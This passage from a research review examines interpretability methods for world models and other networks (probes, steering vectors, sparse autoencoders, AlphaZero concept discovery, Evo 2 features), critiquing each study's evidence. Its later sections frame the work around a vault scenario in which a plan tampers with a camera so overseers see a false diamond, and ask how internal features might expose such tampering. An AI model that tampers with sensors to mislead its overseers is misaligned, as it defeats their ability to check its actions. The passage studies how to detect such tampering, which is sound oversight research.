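A larger change in the probabilities also doesn't show that the ball moved. IRIS can decode its tokens into a picture, so a direct test would shift the reading of the ball's position by ten pixels and check whether the predicted ball appears ten pixels to the side while the paddle and bricks stay where they were. In later frames, the ball should bounce as its new position requires.

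### Steering a physics probe

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) edits the activations of VideoMAE, a video encoder. Alam trained a linear probe on possible and impossible videos from IntPhys. The probe worked best at layer 5, where it was 70.1% accurate. Alam scaled the probe's weight vector to length 1 to get a concept activation vector, v, then added a multiple of v to the activations of every patch of the video.

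At α = 5, the probe's average probability that a video was impossible rose from 0.595 to 1.0, and at α = −5 it fell to about 0. Alam describes this as control over the model's physical expectations. But the edit and the measurement used the same probe at the same layer. If w is the probe's weight vector, h the average activation and b a constant, the new score is

w · (h + αv) + b = old score + α × (length of w)

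The score would change in this way for any linear probe, including one trained on random labels, so the result doesn't show that the encoder uses the direction.

The comparison between layers has a related problem. Adding the vector at any layer from 0 to 5 changed the classification of 25% of the test videos, while adding it at layers 6 to 11 changed none. Alam takes this as evidence that the effect is localised in the earlier part of the network. But a change at layer 6 can't affect a reading at layer 5, because the network computes layer 5 first.

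The edits at layers 0 to 4 are more informative because the change had to pass through later layers before it reached the probe. Repeating them with a random vector of the same length would show whether the effect depends on the physics direction. That test would still measure only a probe score, as Joseph and colleagues did when they removed attention in V-JEPA 2. Alam names decoding the edited states into video as a next step, which would show how an edit changes the picture.

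### Memory circuits and available outputs

When a robber works behind a screen, the current frame doesn't show what he does, so a model can track it only through memory. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) looks for the parts of the network that store and use memories. It finds that DreamerV3's memory is sparse, meaning that few of its numbers are active at a time, and that small subnetworks can keep the full performance on a task. The search for these subnetworks uses task performance, so it doesn't require labels for the memory's contents. It narrows down where to edit but doesn't identify which number represents the diamond.

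The effect of an edit also has to reach an output that someone can examine. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, present WorldModelLens, a software library that runs the same edits on several kinds of world model. Its "intervention replay" reruns a recorded episode, overwrites chosen activations and follows the effect on the model's predicted future. The library lists these outputs for five of its models:

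| Model | Outputs available after an edit |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Frames, reward, end of episode, choice of action, expected future reward |
| IRIS | Frames, reward, end of episode |
| PlaNet, a predecessor of DreamerV3 | Frames, reward |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, choice of action, expected future reward |
| I-JEPA, a joint-embedding model for still images | None except the predicted encodings |

An experimenter could edit DreamerV3's latent representation of the diamond and look at the predicted frames. In TD-MPC2, the same edit might change the predicted reward, but many other changes to the scene could affect the reward in the same way. For I-JEPA, the experimenter would first have to train a decoder or a probe to interpret the prediction.

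WorldModelLens is still at an early stage. Challagundla and colleagues demonstrate it in depth only on I-JEPA, and some of its other versions re-create an architecture without loading the original trained weights. They also compared I-JEPA's attention weights with a measure of how much each image patch contributed to the prediction. In three of the four layers, the agreement was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so attention is a poor guide to where an edit will matter.

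### Maps that fit any explanation

Editing along a single direction assumes that the network represents the fact along a straight line. If it doesn't, an experimenter might use a more flexible map that converts the latent state into new coordinates and assigns one of them to the fact. The experimenter changes that coordinate, converts the result back into a latent state and continues running the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, such experiments can support almost any explanation of what a network is doing.

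One of their tasks uses only numbers. A network receives four vectors and must answer "yes" if the statements "x₁ = x₂" and "x₃ = x₄" are both true or both false. A natural explanation is that it checks the two equalities separately and then compares the results. To test this, the experimenter takes an input for which both statements are true and replaces the coordinate for "x₁ = x₂" with its value from an input where those vectors differ. If the explanation is right, the answer should change to "no". The score is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the explanation predicts.

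With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues got scores above 80% even from networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. On a language task where the model must work out who receives an object, flexible maps scored 100% on randomly initialised language models.

The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different internal states and that every possible answer follows from some internal state. The map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the state, computes the answer the explanation requires after the swap, and returns a state that produces that answer. In a counterexample from the Alignment Research Center, a reporter uses similar freedom to treat an edit as a code for a hypothetical.

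None of the theorem's conditions involves language. It requires a countable set of inputs, but Sutter and colleagues note that digital images qualify because each pixel has a finite number of values. A world model that discards part of its input might violate the condition that different inputs produce different states. The theorem would then not apply to that model, but this would not make a flexible map trustworthy.

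One reply is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to contain such a table. All the edits along probe directions in the Atari and VideoMAE experiments meet this restriction. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, as expected if the score measured something the model had learned. But they say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model.

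For some world models, there is a better theoretical reason to prefer linear maps. Klindt and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a joint-embedding encoder recovers the true variables up to a rotation or reflection. The linear maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments are exactly rotations and reflections, so more flexible maps are unnecessary when those assumptions hold. This reason doesn't apply when the assumptions fail, as they did for the recordings of a trained Reacher agent.

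Another reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. When they tested a learned map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it scored low. For a vault, this would mean fitting the map on some rooms and kinds of tampering and testing it on others. An untrained world model would be a useful control here, as it is for probes.

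### Finding the direction without labels

Once the experimenter has a direction, the edit and the rollout need no labels. Labels are usually necessary to find the direction, but activation patching offers another way to choose what to edit. It copies part of the internal state from one run of a model into another. If the copy carries a fact with it, the second run's predictions should become more like the first's. Challagundla and colleagues measure this with

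recovery = (patched − original) / (source − original)

where each term is a score for the prediction. Suppose the score is the probability that the diamond is visible after the screen comes down. If it is 0.9 in the source run, 0.1 in the original and 0.7 after the copy, the recovery is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%.

For the vault, a search without labels for the hidden diamond could go like this:

1. Collect latent states from many recordings in which the screen is up.
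2. Continue each rollout with actions that pull the screen down, and note whether the last predicted frame shows a diamond.
3. Pair states whose predicted frames match while the screen is up but differ once it is down.
4. Copy parts of one state into the other, and look for the smallest part that changes the last frame but leaves the earlier ones alone.
5. Repeat the copy in other rooms, and compare it with copying random parts of the same size.

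People still have to recognise a diamond in a predicted frame, but they don't have to know whether one was really behind the screen. The pairs depend only on what the model predicts, so the search looks for information the model uses, even if that information is wrong.

The search finds nothing if the model has discarded the diamond's location, because step 3 then yields no pairs. It may also fail if the model stores the location in different parts of the latent state on different occasions, since a part found in one room would not work in the next. The search also requires that a known action can expose at least some kinds of tampering. The experimenter could use those cases to find the relevant part of the latent state, then read the same part for plans where no such action is known. That reading may not be correct for the new plans, just as a labelled probe may not generalise.

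## Case reports of concepts found first and named afterwards

Probing starts with a property someone has already chosen, such as whether the diamond is on its pedestal. An owner who doesn't know how a plan might tamper with the vault can't list every property worth checking. Researchers can instead find recurring patterns in the activations without labels, then work out what each pattern stands for. Trained networks may not meet the assumptions of the identifiability theorems, so researchers have to check each pattern after they find it.

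### Features and symbols

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains the two ways in which it differs from an ordinary autoencoder: it has more latent features than inputs, and a constraint keeps most of them near zero. The method works like this:

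1. Run the model on many inputs and record the activation vector x at one layer.
2. Compute a strength for every feature, z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Rebuild the activation from the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on: x′ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …
4. Adjust everything that is learned to minimise ‖x − x′‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths).
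5. For each feature, collect the inputs on which it is strongest and look for what they have in common.

The λ term favours directions that can rebuild many activations with a low total strength. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two directions rebuild it with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The third rebuilds it alone with a strength of 5, so the penalty is lower. If activations often lie along this third direction, the penalty pushes the autoencoder towards giving them their own feature.

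A discrete codebook simplifies the activations further by replacing each vector with the number of the nearest of K reference vectors. During training, each reference vector moves towards the average of the activations assigned to it. If reference vectors 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations (0.9, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.1) both become 1. The codebook discards the difference between them, whereas a sparse autoencoder could still record how strongly each feature is present.

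Neither method names its features or symbols. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for models of DNA, adds a separate naming step that fits regressions between the features and known properties, such as sequence length or an experimental measurement. Its documentation describes this as an initial step rather than a fully validated discovery tool.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an expected result. A search procedure uses the network to compare lines of play. AlphaZero doesn't learn a world model of chess, because its search already has the rules. But its network contains no language, and players can compare what it learned with centuries of human chess knowledge.

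The first study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), began with known concepts and fitted linear probes for them, including king safety and whether a player still has both bishops. Short programs, including parts of the chess engine Stockfish 8, computed the labels for about 100,000 positions from human games. The probes predicted many concepts poorly before about 32,000 training steps and much better afterwards. Their scores usually stopped rising about halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers either select moves or compute something outside the list of human concepts.

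McGrath and colleagues noticed a property that nobody had labelled when they examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 of these positions where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that the network looks slightly ahead, while Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search.

They also searched without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes every activation as a sum of shared patterns in non-negative amounts. People could make sense of some patterns, but most of those in later layers "remain unexplained". Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar difference between early and later layers in another chess network. Early layers encoded human concepts with up to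 85% accuracy, and deeper ones with only 50–65%. Human labels may therefore be worst at describing the layers that most influence the move.

### Concepts from the search tree

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human games lack. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. In each position AlphaZero's search considers many continuations and prefers one. The team assumed that a preferred line contains more of some concept than a rejected line, and looked for a vector v that measures this concept:

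minimise the sum of |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. If they are (2, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 1), the vector (0, 1, 0) works because 5 is greater than 3. The constraint has to include a minimum difference, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. The team also ran the method with the inequality reversed, for plans that avoid something.

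These pairs serve the same purpose as a statement and its negation in contrast-consistent search (CCS), but they don't require language. They also don't require human labels, because AlphaZero's search determines which line is better. A world model that plans by comparing rollouts could supply similar pairs.

Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's test positions, and trained it on other examples of the concept. They kept a concept only if this training improved performance on the test positions more than training on random positions did. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

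The second filter was for novelty. The team collected activations from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games, for every number of directions. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

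### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first attempted puzzles built on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

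| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Without it, White would be lost. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

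The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Players solve whole numbers of puzzles, and scores rose for 8 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, so the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. The gain would still be clear with an error of that size, but less decisive. Each concept was also tried on only one player, and no comparison group took the second test without seeing the solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have prompted the players to look for unusual moves, and they call the result a proof of concept.

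The study is still the strongest case here of people learning something from a network's internals that they had not known to ask about. They learned a way of choosing moves rather than a true statement about the world. The researchers never gave the concepts proper names. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such description oversimplifies. They also drew a graph of how the new concepts relate to known ones, such as control of space.

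The concepts are also "novel" only in a limited sense. The filter compares a concept with a sample of recorded games, and the players solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching. The elements of the plans were often familiar, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmasters. Because the domain was chess, the grandmasters could also verify the answer by following AlphaZero's continuation and judging the resulting position themselves.

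### Symbols from V-JEPA 2

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, fitted a codebook to V-JEPA 2, which has no decoder to show what its latent states contain. The data were 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. V-JEPA 2 turns each video into 1,568 vectors, one per patch, with 1,024 numbers each. With the encoder frozen, a learned layer reduced each vector to 256 numbers and scaled it to length 1. A codebook with eight entries then turned each vector into a symbol, and the most common symbol represented each video. Five of the eight entries remained in use.

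Liu compared pairs of actions meant to differ in one physical respect: archery and bowling in grip, kite flying and high jumping in the shape of the main object, and marching and archery in rhythm. These are the approximate shares of videos for three of the actions:

| Action | Symbol 5 | Symbol 4 | Symbol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bowling | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Marching | 70% | 20% | 10% |

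One measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing the symbol reduces uncertainty about the action. A symbol that always distinguished two equally common actions would carry 1 bit. Liu reports 0.036 bits for archery and bowling and 0.117 for marching and archery. The shares in the table give about 0.05 and 0.17 bits, so the published figures are probably in natural-logarithm units, but they are small in either unit. Another measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the two sets of shares directly. For two groups of equal size, it depends on the same quantity as mutual information, so it adds no independent evidence.

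Liu also reports p-values of about 0.0001 or less for the differences, but the tests treat patches from the same video as independent. Liu acknowledges that the effective sample is closer to nine or ten videos per action. At that size, the 10% for bowling corresponds to one video and the figure for marching to about three. If three of 20 videos got an unusual symbol at random, all three would belong to the same action about 21% of the time.

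Even a reliable difference would not show what the symbols track, because archery and bowling also differ in background, with one taking place outdoors and the other in a bowling alley. Liu therefore claims only that the symbols distinguish pairs of actions, not that they encode grip or rhythm, and gives none of them a meaning. The codebook may also have split smoothly varying V-JEPA 2 activations into separate symbols. The study shows that a codebook can be applied to a world model's latent states, but provides little evidence that it finds useful concepts.

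The meaning of a feature is easier to check in a controlled environment. *LpWM* (2026) describes a world model trained to keep most of its latent features inactive. In one test, an agent moves through a two-dimensional space with zones that push it in different ways. The researchers placed the agent at 400 positions and recorded which features were active. The set of active features identified the zone almost perfectly, but the strengths of those features predicted the agent's position better than the set did.

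The zones reflect how the world behaves, and the model separated them by learning to predict the effects of actions. The researchers could interpret the result because they had designed the zones and knew their boundaries. Success with sparsity during training doesn't establish that a sparse autoencoder, which works on a finished model, would find equally clear features in an ordinary world model.

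### A virus feature in a genome model

Evo 2 is a DNA model trained on sequences of the four bases, with no text about what they do. Goodfire and the Arc Institute released a sparse autoencoder that turns 4,096 activations from Evo 2's 26th layer into 32,768 features. One feature, number 19,746, was active on prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. Researchers could name the feature by comparing where it was active with biologists' existing maps of prophages in many genomes.

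*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested the feature on other genomes. In some, it was active almost only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After a clustering step, its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A neural network classifier based on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The unsupervised feature therefore came close to a purpose-built detector, but the name "prophage feature" describes it less well in some genomes than in others.

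Among 32,768 features, some will match any list of annotations by chance. If each irrelevant feature has a one in 1,000 chance of passing a test, about 33 will pass. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used the same autoencoder to look for genomes of biosecurity interest. It selected and displayed its features on the same dataset, so it calls them "descriptive candidate associations". The prophage feature has stronger support because *LAMBDA* tested it on other data.

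*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* trained new sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Evo 2. The task was to tell real differences between genomes from errors made by the software that reports them. The researchers tried 31 combinations of dictionary size and number of active features, so the features depend partly on their choice of settings. They measured whether each feature was active more often among real differences or errors, then compared the features with 15 that already had biological meanings. For example, if a feature is active for 40 of 100 real differences and 20 of 100 errors, the odds ratio is (40/60) / (20/80), or about 2.7. This shows that the feature is useful for the task, but not what it represents.

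Existing annotations may cover only a small fraction of the features a sparse autoencoder learns. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 a leading database contained only about 350 motifs, which are short protein patterns with a known function. The sparse autoencoder in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* has 10,240 features. It was trained on activations from a small protein model that had already been fine-tuned on measured melting temperatures, so labels can shape the features even when the autoencoder itself uses none.

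### Naming a feature for something out of view

Suppose a sparse autoencoder for the SmartVault's predictor had 32,768 features, one of which was active exactly when the diamond was in the room. Finding that feature might take only 25 labelled scenes, compared with the hundreds or thousands that researchers use to train a probe. If every other feature were on or off at random, each would match all 25 yes-or-no labels with a probability of 1 in 2²⁵, so the expected number of accidental matches would be about 0.001. Naming every feature would take far more work, since even ten clips per feature would mean watching 327,680 clips.

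A feature for "the picture shows a diamond" would match the same 25 labels if nobody had tampered with the camera. The owner would then have two candidate features. This is better than having a single probe that might have learned either property, because the owner could flag any plan on which the two features disagreed without knowing which one was correct. But this works only if the dictionary contains both features. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations accurately on average, so if only one recording in 10,000 involves a hidden theft, leaving out what is distinctive about it barely increases the average error.

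Researchers usually name a feature by looking for what the examples that activate it most strongly have in common, and this method is weakest for hidden events. It works better for chess, where the board shows every piece, and for DNA, where biologists can check a sequence against other evidence. If a feature were active only when the diamond was missing behind a screen showing a false picture of it, the clips that activated it most strongly would all show a diamond on its pedestal, and researchers might name it "diamond present". They could correct the mistake by using recordings in which the screen later falls, or by editing the feature and continuing the rollout until the screen comes down. If no later frame or sensor revealed the theft, the diamond's owner would have no example from which to learn the right name.
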